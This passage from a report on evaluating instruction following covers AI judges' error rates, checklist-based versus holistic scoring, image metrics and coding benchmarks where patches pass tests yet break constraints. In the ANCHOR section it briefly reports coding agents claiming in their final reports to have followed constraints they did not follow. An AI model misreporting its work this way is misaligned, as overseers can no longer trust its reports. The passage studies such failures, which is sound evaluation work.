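The result holds only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for both models. Suppose the models truly meet 85% and 84% of constraints, but the second writes more persuasively, so Judge Y passes 50% of that model's failures instead of 40%. The first would score 81.0% and the second 82.1%, so the worse model would rank higher. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this danger when two models are nearly tied.

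In Xu and colleagues' scores, Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself 8.3 points higher than the other two judges did on average, and rated Claude Sonnet 4.6 higher by 8.0 points. These were its two largest increases; for the Gemini models, the increase was about five points. As a result, Opus ranked Sonnet above both Gemini models, while the other judges ranked Sonnet below them. Opus may favour responses like its own, or it may notice merits that the others miss. Without human labels for these items, the scores aren't enough to tell which.

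An evaluator with some human labels can correct for a judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people and the judge grade the same sample of responses, then using the sample to estimate how often the judge is right on each kind. Rearranging the formula above gives the corrected rate:

corrected rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

For Judge Y, the correction turns a measured rate of 83.4% back into 90%. The estimates of *s* and *f* have errors too, so the reported margin of error should include them. The margin is larger for a weak judge, because dividing by a small (s − f) magnifies every error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* adds that evaluators need to either justify using the same *s* and *f* for two models or estimate them separately for each.

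### What accuracy each use needs

This kind of correction adjusts a rate without identifying the mistakes, so it can't fix the verdict on a single recall notice. The manager needs to know how often a notice with a wrong deadline will get through. If one notice in 20 has a wrong deadline and the judge misses 40% of failures, as Judge Y does, one notice in 50 will go out with a wrong deadline. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. For a product recall it probably isn't, so a program or a person should check the deadline, even if an AI judge is good enough for tone.

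When every constraint must pass, a single false alarm is also enough to reject a flawless output. If a judge correctly passes 97% of met constraints and its errors are independent, it will pass a flawless notice with six constraints about 83% of the time, and a flawless picture with 30 questions only about 40% of the time. Using this rule with an AI judge therefore requires a very low rate of false alarms, or a person to review the rejections.

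A developer looking for faults can tolerate more mistakes from a judge, because someone will check each reported failure before acting on it. Judge Y reports 19 failures, of which 9 are real. Checking those 19 may be worth the developer's time if the only alternative is to read all 100 verdicts, but the six failures that Judge Y missed will stay hidden. For this use, the most informative figures are the share of real failures that the judge finds and the share of its reported failures that are real.

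To compare models, a judge needs to detect failures better than chance and make similar mistakes for every model. Errors that shift every model's score by seven points don't affect the comparison, but a two-point shift for only one model can reverse a close result. The evaluator should use the same judge throughout and treat small gaps as ties unless human labels support them.

A judge used for training must be accurate on the responses the system learns to produce, which may look nothing like those it was tested on. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a consistent error, such as giving full credit to partly met constraints, rewards the system for repeating the same mistake.

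## Whether splitting a request gives better judgments than judging it whole

Splitting a request into questions takes more work than asking for one verdict, so it should produce better judgments to justify the effort. Two comparisons described earlier suggest that it does. Qin and colleagues' experts agreed with one another more on yes/no questions than on grades, and Wen and colleagues' question-based scores matched people's choices better than an AI judge's grades did. Other comparisons have been less favourable, and the result often depends on how people produced the gold labels.

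### Probabilities for single elements

Kamath and colleagues designed a scoring method called Soft-TIFA for GenEval 2, whose prompts contain between three and ten elements (objects, attributes, counts and relations). It writes one question per element, using the templates that produced the prompts, so it can't skip any. As VQAScore does for a whole prompt, it uses the probability that the judge gives to the expected answer instead of a plain yes or no. If the probabilities for a picture are p₁ to pₙ, there are two ways to combine them:

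arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For the prompt "two metal toys", a judge might be 95% sure that a picture shows toys, 95% sure that they are metal and only 20% sure that there are two. The arithmetic mean of these scores is 0.70 and the geometric mean is 0.57. A picture with 70% for each element would score 0.70 both ways. The geometric mean therefore penalises one likely failure more than mild doubt about every element.

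To test the method, people ticked the elements that each picture got right, and a picture counted as correct only if they ticked every element. The table shows how often each metric scores a randomly chosen correct picture above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing gives 50%. All four metrics used the same judge, Qwen3-VL. Some pictures were generated from the original prompts and others from longer rewrites, but every metric compared the picture with the original prompt.

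| Method | All pictures | From original prompts | From rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | 94.5% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | 93.0% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| VQAScore | 92.4% | 93.5% | 90.5% |
| TIFA | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.2% |

Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean did best, but splitting the prompt explains only part of its lead. TIFA also splits the prompt but came last overall. With the arithmetic mean, Soft-TIFA was only 0.6 points ahead of VQAScore overall and behind it on pictures from the original prompts. Switching to the geometric mean added another 1.5 points.

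The test also suits Soft-TIFA unusually well. Soft-TIFA's questions match the elements that people ticked, and its geometric mean resembles the all-or-nothing rule for turning those ticks into a verdict. The resemblance is weaker for long prompts. If nine elements of a picture score 95% and one scores 20%, the geometric mean is still 81%, although people would probably fail the picture. This may be one reason Soft-TIFA gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image an average of 44.6%, while people judged only 31.0% of the model's pictures fully correct.

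A more lasting advantage of Soft-TIFA may be that it stays accurate for longer as image generators change. Kamath and colleagues repeated the test with three judges released between August 2024 and September 2025. VQAScore increasingly disagreed with people on pictures from generators newer than the judge, while Soft-TIFA lost much less accuracy. They suggest that changes in how pictures look have less effect on the answer to a question about one element, but warn that Soft-TIFA could also drift from human judgment over a longer period.

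### Image metrics on other tests

People who invent a metric usually also choose the pictures that test it. Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, warned that they may unwittingly pick examples that suit their method. The results in *DEPICT* fit this warning. The researchers ran several metrics on one judge, Qwen3.5-27B, so that differences between judges could not affect the comparison. The first three columns give rank correlations with human ratings, and the last two give accuracy:

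| Method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF | Winoground | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 | 44.5% | 34.7% |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 64.8% | 19.1% |
| VQAScore | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 | 75.5% | 84.7% |
| DEPICT | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 | 74.5% | 86.9% |

Leaving DEPICT aside, VQAScore does best on GenAI-Bench, which researchers behind VQAScore helped create. Soft-TIFA does best on TIFA160, which the TIFA team created and whose raters graded pictures by how many elements were missing. On RichHF, which neither team built, VQAScore is only slightly ahead. The comparison leaves out the geometric-mean version of Soft-TIFA, which was the better version on GenEval 2.

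VQAScore's lead is clearer on Winoground, where the pictures differ in who does what to whom. Questions about single details can lose that information, as they did for the happy and angry people in Lin and colleagues' example.

The negation column shows a different fault. Many question-based metrics count "yes" as the right answer to every question. If a prompt asks for a street without cars and the question is "Are there cars in the street?", a faithful picture gets a "no" and is marked as a failure. The recall notice would have the same problem if a checklist asked "Does the notice mention the supplier?" instead of "Does it avoid any mention of the supplier?" Careful writers can word every question so that "yes" means success, but a model that writes thousands of questions may not word them all that way.

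DEPICT has the judge answer each question twice, once from the picture and once from the prompt alone. The score for a question is the probability that the two answers agree:

agreement = P(yes, picture) × P(yes, prompt) + P(no, picture) × P(no, prompt)

For the street, suppose the judge gives "no" a probability of 0.90 from the picture and 0.95 from the prompt, and "yes" the remainder. The agreement is 0.86, whereas a metric that always treats "yes" as correct would give the picture 0.10. Questions that the prompt doesn't clearly answer count for less. With the same questions, this rule raised accuracy on negated prompts from 19.1% to 88.3%. It also raised the correlation on GenAI-Bench from 0.546 to 0.671, so much of the gap between splitting and VQAScore there came from wrongly assuming that the answer should always be "yes". But on RichHF, the correlation fell from 0.636 to 0.612.

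The final DEPICT score is the average of this question-based score and VQAScore's single probability. The average matched human ratings better than either score alone on all three rated sets, plausibly because the two scores make different mistakes that partly cancel out. But it beat the best existing method by only 0.022 on GenAI-Bench, and its smaller gains on the other two sets could be due to chance.

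Which method does better also depends on the kind of constraint. These are some of the rank correlations Kasaei and colleagues found between metrics and human scores. Like TIFA and the Davidsonian Scene Graph, DA Score splits the prompt, and its parts are questions about objects and their attributes.

| Kind of prompt | VQAScore | TIFA | Davidsonian Scene Graph | DA Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.678 | 0.684 | 0.599 | 0.772 |
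| Shape | 0.405 | 0.336 | 0.388 | 0.463 |
| Texture | 0.701 | 0.423 | 0.628 | 0.711 |
| Counting | 0.473 | 0.526 | 0.469 | 0.462 |
| Position in depth | 0.339 | 0.195 | 0.427 | 0.297 |
| Left, right, above, below | 0.533 | 0.311 | 0.328 | 0.318 |
| Other relations | 0.495 | 0.351 | 0.470 | 0.453 |
| Complex | 0.638 | 0.519 | 0.411 | 0.488 |

At least one of the three question-based metrics beats VQAScore on five of the eight kinds of prompt, but no single one does so on more than three. For a mixture of prompts, VQAScore is the best single choice of the four, averaging 0.53 across the rows. DA Score is next at 0.50. The metrics run on different underlying models, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from splitting the request and how much from the quality of the judge.

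The quality of the judge can matter far more than whether the request is split. Saxon and colleagues built T2IScoreScore, a test with 165 prompts, each paired with pictures that contain progressively more errors. If the prompt describes a boy in a green shirt with some fruit, one group of pictures might lack the fruit, another might show a blue shirt, and a third might have both errors. A good metric should score the third group below the other two, but the test doesn't rank the two single errors. TIFA, which splits the prompt into questions for a model to answer about the picture, had an ordering score of 77.9 with GPT-4V as the judge and 38.7 with a weaker model, Fuyu. CLIPScore, which doesn't use questions, scored 71.4 and needed roughly a millionth of the computing that the GPT-4V versions did.

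CLIPScore also did better than every question-based metric at separating neighbouring groups of pictures, with 90.7 against at most 85.0. This result is weaker than it looks because the measure counts the size of the difference between two groups but ignores its direction. If each group has one picture, any two different scores count as perfect separation, even if the worse picture scores higher. CLIPScore almost never gives two pictures the same score, while a metric based on the share of "yes" answers often does. The ordering measure is biased against CLIPScore, since it penalises small differences between equally faulty pictures.

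These results are from 2024, and the test didn't include VQAScore. They are useful mainly as a warning that a list of questions doesn't help much if the judge can't answer them.

### Grades and checklists for text

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, reused the 250 INFOBENCH responses that Qin and colleagues' experts had both graded and checked with questions. Two AI judges did the same tasks. The table gives Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly a judge and the experts order the items, from 0 for no relation to 1 for perfect agreement:

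| Procedure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One grade | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| One grade, with three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Questions asked separately | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Questions asked separately, with examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |
| Questions asked together | 0.167 | 0.166 |

Grading the whole response scores higher in the table, but the rows use different gold labels: a judge's grades are compared with the experts' grades, and its answers with the experts' answers. The experts' own grades and checklist results ordered the responses only moderately alike, with a tau of about 0.53. The figures therefore show that GPT-4o imitates human grading somewhat better than human question-answering, but not which procedure better identifies the response that followed the request. Huynh and colleagues tested differences between versions of each procedure for statistical significance, but not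 the difference between grades and questions.

They suggest that the rule for combining answers may explain the poor results for questions, because the share of "yes" answers weights every constraint equally. That can't be the main cause of the lowest scores, because GPT-4o's tau rose from 0.167 to 0.464 when it answered the questions separately under the same rule. Equal weighting might still explain some of the smaller gap that remains.

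Results on student essays were also mixed. On one argumentative essay task, GPT-4o agreed with people more when it graded five criteria separately, with examples (0.472 to 0.554), than when it gave one overall grade (0.437). Huynh and colleagues note that the overall instructions for this task were especially complicated. But on the same essays, Llama agreed with people more on the overall grade (0.576) than on any single criterion (at most 0.559). Complicated instructions may make splitting more useful for some judges, but apparently not for all.

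A company's experience suggests using both methods. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, describe an evaluation based on real requests from internal applications at the technology company T-Tech. They began by having an AI judge choose the better of two responses to every request, whatever the task. The judge's agreement with expert annotators (kappa) was 0.62. They then chose a procedure for each type of task:

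- For classification and information extraction, the judge compared the response with a correct answer that people had checked. Kappa for these tasks rose from 0.63 to 0.88.
- For content generation, the judge graded each criterion on a checklist and then gave an overall verdict. This was the best procedure they tried for such tasks, with a kappa of 0.79.
- For summaries, the judge did best when it read the checklist as guidance and gave only one verdict, with a kappa of 0.68.

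Across the open-ended tasks, kappa rose from 0.57 to 0.72. The gain supports giving judges a checklist, but it doesn't show that adding up the checklist answers beats an overall verdict, since the judge still gave an overall verdict in both open-ended procedures. Tsymboi and colleagues also picked the best of several procedures for each task. Unless they confirmed the choice on fresh examples, the figures probably overstate the improvement a little.

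For the recall notice, the content-generation procedure would make the judge check the date before giving its verdict. But the judge could still decide that good writing made up for a wrong date.

### Splitting the answer or splitting the request

A judge can split the output instead of the request. Given a recall notice, it could list every claim in the notice and check whether each one is correct. Response A would pass because all its claims are true, even though it omits the deadline. A list made from the manager's request would include the deadline, so the judge would notice the omission.

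Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured this difference on a related task. Judges received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partially or not at all. A candidate that was correct but left something out counted as partially supported. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose answers have several parts, the accuracy of the four procedures was as follows:

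| Judge | Split the candidate | Judge it whole | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 75.5% |

Across four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging the candidate answer whole beat splitting it by 7 to 15.5 points. The difference came from the partial cases. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of them when it split the candidate answer, but 87% when it split the reference answer. Telling the judge to consider completeness didn't help in a smaller test, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78% when splitting the candidate answer, with or without that instruction.

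The checklists in instruction-following benchmarks come from the request, so they resemble splitting the reference, which did best in Zhang's results. Those results are therefore a poor argument against checklists, even though one form of splitting did much worse than a holistic verdict. They do support the earlier point that omissions are easier to notice with a list of what should be there.

Splitting the candidate beat the holistic verdict by 0.5 to 3.25 points on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions that contradict the reference. The lead was statistically clear for only two of the four judges. Checking individual claims may make contradictions easier to spot. A judge looking for an invented injury in the recall notice would have the same reason to check it claim by claim.

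The ASQA labels strongly favour splitting the reference. Zhang made each partial answer by keeping half of the reference's items, so a judge that lists the reference's items and looks for missing ones checks almost exactly what the label measures. Zhang then relabelled 60 of the answers from all three datasets and accepted nine that the original labels called partial. One gave the date on which the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution but not the date on which Congress passed it. Under this looser standard for a complete answer, the order reversed, and splitting the candidate came first for every judge while splitting the reference came last. The differences were only a few answers, though, and Zhang supplied all the new labels.

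On ASQA, splitting the reference used 28% to 29% more text than a holistic verdict and greatly improved accuracy. On QAMPARI, where answers are long lists, splitting used 63% to 69% more text and barely improved accuracy, because the holistic judges were already over 99% accurate.

### One question at a time or all at once

An evaluator with a checklist can give the judge all the questions in one call, or make a separate call for each. Pan and colleagues compared the two on disputed verdicts about text, with and without asking the judge to explain its reasoning first. The figures are balanced accuracy:

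| Procedure | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, without reasoning | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| All at once, with reasoning | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| Separately, without reasoning | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| Separately, with reasoning | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Judging each criterion in a separate call was 7 to 12 points more accurate than judging the whole list in one call, and reasoning added 7 to 9 points. For the Qwen model, reasoning through the whole list in one call worked about as well as separate calls without reasoning, so an evaluator who can't make a call for every criterion could try that first.

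Pan and colleagues say that a judge handling many criteria at once has more to keep track of and may neglect some, but their results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. With reasoning, GPT-4.1 gained 26 points from separate calls on conversations with several turns, but less than 2 points on requests with a system prompt. Yet most of the system-prompt cases came from a source averaging 9.8 criteria per request, compared with 6.1 for the source of most conversation cases. If the number of criteria were the main problem, GPT-4.1 should have gained more on the system-prompt cases.

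Judges also agreed more closely when they used separate calls with reasoning. When three judges answered everything at once without reasoning, their scores for one model on CFBench ranged from 55% to 80%. With separate calls and reasoning, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%, which cut the spread from 25 points to 12. Because both the calls and the reasoning changed, the comparison can't separate their effects. Closer agreement also doesn't guarantee that the judges became more accurate.

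For images, Ban and colleagues found almost no difference between asking a judge all the questions in one call and asking them separately. On the questions that a person had already answered, the single call was more accurate for all three judges, but by at most 1.7 points. The two procedures gave the same answer to 93.8% of questions on average, so the team chose the single call to save money.

No experiment explains why text and images differ here, but there are several possible reasons:

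- Pan and colleagues kept only the criteria on which judges had disagreed when answering all at once. Many of their labels also came from judges that looked at each criterion separately. Both choices favour separate calls. Ban and colleagues did not select questions this way.
- The judges differed. Pan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-32B, while Ban and colleagues used newer models such as Gemini 3 Flash, which may be better at working through a list.
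- Answering all at once can push a judge towards "yes". Huynh and colleagues saw this in their text judges, but Ban and colleagues' two stronger judges said "yes" about as often as the person did.
- A picture question often concerns one visible detail, whereas a criterion such as "keeps the persona throughout" requires the judge to go back through the whole text.

The selection of cases probably explains only part of the difference. Huynh and colleagues didn't select INFOBENCH responses for disagreement, and both of their judges still did far better with separate questions. Running one current model both ways on unselected text and image questions would help separate the remaining explanations.

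### What favours each method, and a test to decide

Splitting the request works best when the evaluator needs to find omissions, when the constraints are mostly independent, and when someone can write reliable questions. It also seems safer when an older judge assesses pictures from newer generators. An overall verdict works better when meaning depends on how the parts fit together, or when automatically generated questions are likely to misrepresent a request, as they do with negation. For open-ended writing, the best current choice is probably a judge that works through a checklist and then gives an overall verdict.

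Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a good judgment. Splitting did well where people had ticked elements or counted what was missing, and less well where an incomplete answer was labeled acceptable. An experiment could separate the effect of the labeling method from any real advantage in accuracy by comparing judgments of the same outputs with two sets of human labels. One group would check each constraint, and another group, who had never seen the checklist, would decide whether they could use the output as it was.

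A single AI model would then judge each output in four ways: giving an overall verdict, giving an overall verdict after reading the checklist, answering all the checklist questions in one call, and answering each question in a separate call. Each method should have the same total limit on reasoning, so that separate calls don't do better just because the judge can reason for longer. The outputs should be a random sample covering requests of different lengths, some with independent constraints and others with constraints that depend on one another.

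If splitting matched both groups better, the case for it would be strong. If it better matched only the people who had checked constraints, while the overall verdict better predicted which outputs people could use, evaluators would have to choose a method based on what they wanted to measure. The shop manager, for example, would want the overall verdict when deciding whether to send the notice and the constraint checks when correcting it.

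## Whether code that passes its tests has followed the request

A program can count the words in a recall notice but can't check whether the notice makes sense. A computer can test code by running it, so if any automatic check could show by itself that an output follows a request, it would be a test of code.

### How tests decide whether code works

A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number and uses a "for" loop. A test might run the function on the input 10 and expect 55. A recursive function, which calls itself instead of looping, gives the same answers, so it passes every test of its results but breaks the constraint.

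An AI agent working on existing software usually submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule that a patch resolves the reported problem only if it passes all of the benchmark's tests. This strictness is justified because one failed test reveals a definite fault, and the share of tests passed would be hard to interpret. Most tests in an established project cover features that already worked, so a patch that changed nothing could still pass nearly all of them. The cattrs code described earlier passed 67 of 69 tests and could still overwrite good data.

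### The case for relying on tests

Surge AI's sentence about migrating birds could pass IFEval's checks, but nonsense code will fail any reasonable set of tests. Tests that check the code's results also accept any working solution, however unusual, and a confident explanation can't change the outcome.

Test results are also a good guide to which agents follow constraints. In ANCHOR, Zhu and colleagues tested 19 pairings of a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and working instructions. Pairings that solved more tasks also tended to meet more constraints, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

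For a single patch, however, passing the tests is weak evidence of compliance. Across 18 of the pairings, agents on average met every checklist item in 6.8% of the tasks they solved and 5.1% of those they failed. Test results can help a lot in choosing between agents, but anyone deciding whether to accept a particular patch still has to check the constraints.

### Adding style rules to coding tasks

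SWE-IF first appeared in October 2025 under the title "Vibe Checker". Zhong and colleagues compiled 30 instructions about code, each with a program that returns pass or fail. Most of these programs use Ruff, a linter (a tool that inspects source code without running it). One instruction limits lines to 79 characters, another limits the number of branches in a function, and a third requires documentation in a particular format.

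The team added five instructions to each of 2,195 tasks from two benchmarks, one of everyday programming and one of contest problems. Models either received all five at once or wrote a solution first and revised it as the instructions arrived one by one.

None of the instructions asked for a change in what the code does, but adding them still made the code fail its tests more often. When 31 models received all five instructions at once, their pass rate on the everyday tasks fell by about 6% on average, which would turn a pass rate of 50% into 47%. When the models received the instructions one at a time, they followed more of them, but their pass rate fell by over 9%. There were exceptions, such as Claude 4 Opus, which did about 2% better on the everyday tasks when it received all five instructions at once.

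The loss is partly due to how the team chose the instructions. They dropped any that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90% of the time without a loss of function, so the remaining ones were more likely to cause problems. Zhu and colleagues instead selected constraints that shouldn't prevent an agent from finishing the task. In their test, adding constraints changed the completion rate by about 0.1 percentage points on average, although individual agents gained or lost several points.

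When given all five instructions at once on the everyday tasks, Claude 4 Opus followed 85.6% of individual instructions, but it followed all five on only 46.8% of tasks. If the failures had been independent, it would have followed all five on 46%. These failures therefore cluster much less than those on COMPLEXIF's checklists.

### What programmers prefer

Zhong and colleagues also compared their scores with ratings based on more than 800,000 votes about code on LMArena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena. They combined two scores for each model: the share of original tasks that passed the tests, and the share of instructions followed when the model received one at a time. With a weight α on instructions, the formula is:

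combined score = α × instruction score + (1 − α) × test score

The score combining instruction following and test results tracked the ratings better than either did alone. On everyday tasks, the best weight on instruction following was 40% when the comparison used the size of the ratings and 70% when it used only the order of the models. Instruction following alone also predicted that order better than test results alone. On contest problems, test results were the better single predictor, which makes sense because a contest answer only has to be correct.

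The combined score was almost certain to do at least as well as either score alone, because the team chose the weight that best fit the ratings and the options included 0 and 1, which use only one score. With only about 30 rated models, some of the improvement may also be due to chance. The result is still good evidence that test scores miss something programmers care about, because instruction following alone fit the ratings better than test scores alone for everyday tasks. But the result concerns whole models, and the voters had not asked for these instructions.

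### Constraints from code review

Before a software project accepts a patch, its maintainers usually review the code and may ask for changes. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned such requests into tests. In one task, a data library silently accepts a type of number that it can't export. The functional test checks that the library now raises an error, and the constraint test checks that the error message names the unsupported type.

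The benchmark has 303 tasks from 75 Python projects. Each task comes with one patch that passes the functional test but breaks the constraint, and another that passes both. These show that the constraint adds something to the functional requirement and that a patch can satisfy both. Four models received the constraint in writing along with the problem:

| Model | Patches that passed the functional tests | Patches that also met the constraint | Share of working patches that broke it |
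|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 160 | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 130 | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 187 | 120 | 35.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28 | 13 | 53.6% |
| Total | 644 | 423 | 34.3% |

An evaluator who ran only the functional tests would have accepted 221 patches that broke a stated constraint. Such patches are probably less common in ordinary work, because He and colleagues kept only tasks in which a natural repair could break the constraint. The constraints came from real reviews, but AI agents adapted them to other projects and planted the bugs.

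Telling the models about the constraint helped GPT-5.5 much more than GPT-5.4 mini. Among GPT-5.4 mini's working patches, the share that met the constraint rose from 50.7% to 64.2%. But the number of working patches fell from 217 to 187, so the number that passed both kinds of test rose only from 110 to 120. GPT-5.5 passed both kinds of test on 52.8% of all tasks, up from 41.3%, with almost no drop in the number of working patches. Each model had only one attempt per task in each condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

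### Design rules that nobody wrote down

Yu and colleagues studied constraints that the agents had not been told about. Their benchmark, SWE-Shield, links 495 reported problems in six projects to 1,787 design constraints drawn from past review discussions. One constraint requires a file-locking function to catch only a specific error, because catching a broader class could break existing programs.

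On the easier of the benchmark's two sets, the best agent passed the tests on 77.0% of tasks, but passed them and satisfied every applicable constraint on only 34.6% of all tasks. On the harder set, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the tests on 13.4% of tasks and GPT-5 on 30.4%, yet each satisfied the applicable constraints in about 40% of its patches.

Yu and colleagues used Cramér's V to measure the relation between passing tests and respecting constraints. It is 0 when two properties are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. It ranged from 0 to 0.12 for the seven agents, so knowing that a patch had passed its tests gave almost no information about whether it respected the project's design.

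This result is uncertain. Yu and colleagues write that they excluded patches to which no constraint applied, but all seven values can be reproduced from the paper's percentages if those patches count as failing to satisfy the constraints. The figures therefore don't isolate patches that broke a rule. Errors by the AI judges could also hide a real association. Even so, the gap between passing the tests and satisfying the design constraints is substantial. For the best agent on the easier set, at least 21% of all tasks ended with a patch that passed the tests but violated a constraint, even assuming that every patch without an applicable constraint passed.

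Better tests could catch some of these violations. In the web framework Django, developers fixed a problem with duplicate results by adding a call to "distinct()". The patch passed the tests, but developers later withdrew it because it didn't work properly with the PostgreSQL database. They didn't adopt a different solution for nearly ten years. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro also used "distinct()" and passed every test in the benchmark. A test with PostgreSQL could have caught this. It would be much harder to write a test for whether a patch reuses existing code in the way the maintainers prefer.

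When Yu and colleagues gave agents the relevant constraints and asked them to revise their patches, the violation rate fell but remained above 30%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 37.2% to 30.8%. GPT-5 passed slightly more tests after revising, and the other models passed fewer.

### Constraints on how the work is done

ANCHOR, published in October 2026, also tests how an agent works. Its 358 tasks include constraints on which files the agent may change, which tools it may use and what it must report at the end. Each task has about eight single constraints on average. The benchmark also scores relations between constraints, such as an instruction to reproduce a bug before fixing it. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 with the scaffold Cline, met 70.1% of single constraints and 63.7% of relations, but it met every item on only 19.0% of tasks. It solved 43.6% of tasks, so at least 24.6% of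 tasks ended with working code that failed at least one item.

An agent can't meet a relation that requires two constraints together more often than it meets the harder of the two, so lower scores on relations don't by themselves show that agents struggle to coordinate constraints. Requiring a certain order does seem to add difficulty. Agents in the main comparison met 58.1% of relations that required constraints jointly, but only 46.7% of those that also required a certain order. The constraints in the two groups differed, however, which could explain part of the gap.

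The strict score can also fail an agent that rightly sacrifices a less important constraint. The agent passes the priority relation, but the sacrificed constraint still counts as a failed item, so the whole task fails. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that fixing it would require labels showing which constraints no longer apply.

Agents followed prohibitions more often than instructions to do something. They met an average of 72.4% of constraints about dependencies and build tools, but only 41.0% of those about reporting. An agent can often obey a prohibition by doing very little, but to report accurately it must keep track of everything it did.

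### Judging what tests can't reach

A linter can't check whether an agent planned its work properly or whether a web page behaves as requested. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses AI judge agents for these checks, which can open the project's files, run commands, operate the finished program in a browser and take screenshots before giving a verdict.

The benchmark has 100 software projects, each built over about seven rounds of instructions with about 13 constraints per round. People decided how to check each item. Scripts check keywords and exact quantities, while judge agents check things like programming style and the order of steps. Judge agents also check all functional requirements, which are too complex for simple scripts.

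To test the method, people checked 600 of the verdicts:

| What was checked | Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | Script | 92.1% |
| Constraints | Judge agent | 92.4% |
| Functions of the finished program | Judge agent | 85.5% |

The scripts did no better than the judge agents, although they checked the more clear-cut constraints. An AI model wrote the scripts, so a script could return the same wrong result every time. Functions were harder to judge than constraints, and even the two human annotators initially agreed on only 85% of them.

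An error rate of nearly 8% means about one wrong verdict per round. GLM-5.2 met 80.4% of constraints on average but every constraint in only 12.7% of rounds, and a few such errors could change the second, all-or-nothing score considerably. Wen and colleagues also note that judge agents cost more than scripts because they may need many steps to reach a verdict.

Judges that read a record of the work can be too lenient. Zhu and colleagues compared their AI judge with five software engineers on 480 items, and it matched the engineers' majority verdict 89.4% of the time. The judge sometimes passed an agent that had done only part of what a constraint required, or had done the right steps in the wrong order. It was also sometimes more lenient than the engineers when the agent acknowledged a constraint in its final report but had not followed it.

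### When a check rejects valid code

Adding more tests could catch more violations, but a bad test can reject code that did what the user asked. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both missed violations and wrongful rejections in checks written by AI agents. For each of 291 tasks, an agent received a written requirement and a reference solution, and had to write checks along with the situations in which to run them. The researchers then ran the checks on one program that violated the requirement and on at least two that satisfied it, including the reference solution.

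| Agent | Caught the violation | Rejected valid code | Right about every program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

The checks rejected valid code on 15% to 27% of tasks, mainly because agents copied details of the reference solution that weren't in the requirement. For example, if the only requirement is that a function raise an error, a check for the reference solution's exact error message would reject valid code with a different message.

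Another experiment on 100 tasks supports this explanation. The researchers gave agents the violating program as the reference, without telling them it was wrong. The agents' checks then rejected the correct program on 12% to 41% of tasks, up from 0% to 15%.

All the violating programs had passed the original projects' tests, which shows that code can pass its tests without following the request. The result doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers discarded every violating program that those tests caught.

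People who write tests can make the same mistake. One SWE-IF instruction tells models to replace Python's "open()" function with a newer alternative. Some tests replace "open()" with a stand-in while they run, so working code that follows the instruction can fail them. Part of the measured loss of function on everyday tasks may therefore come from this fault in the tests. It can't explain much of the loss on contest problems, where only 0.1% of the instructions concerned libraries.

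To guard against unfair tests, He and colleagues reviewed every task by hand and confirmed that one compliant patch passed. They did not report trying several different compliant patches, as *SpecGuardBench* does, so some of the 221 rejected patches may have been acceptable.

### Whether working code should come first

An evaluator with a test result and a constraint score can average them or use function as a gate, so that code earns credit for its constraints only if it passes the tests:

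gated score = test result (1 or 0) × share of constraints met

Suppose one program fails its tests but meets all five style constraints, and another works but meets only two of them:

| Rule | Broken code, 5 of 5 constraints | Working code, 2 of 5 constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 40% weight on constraints | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Average, 70% weight on constraints | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Function as a gate | 0 | 0.40 |
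| Function and every constraint required | 0 | 0 |

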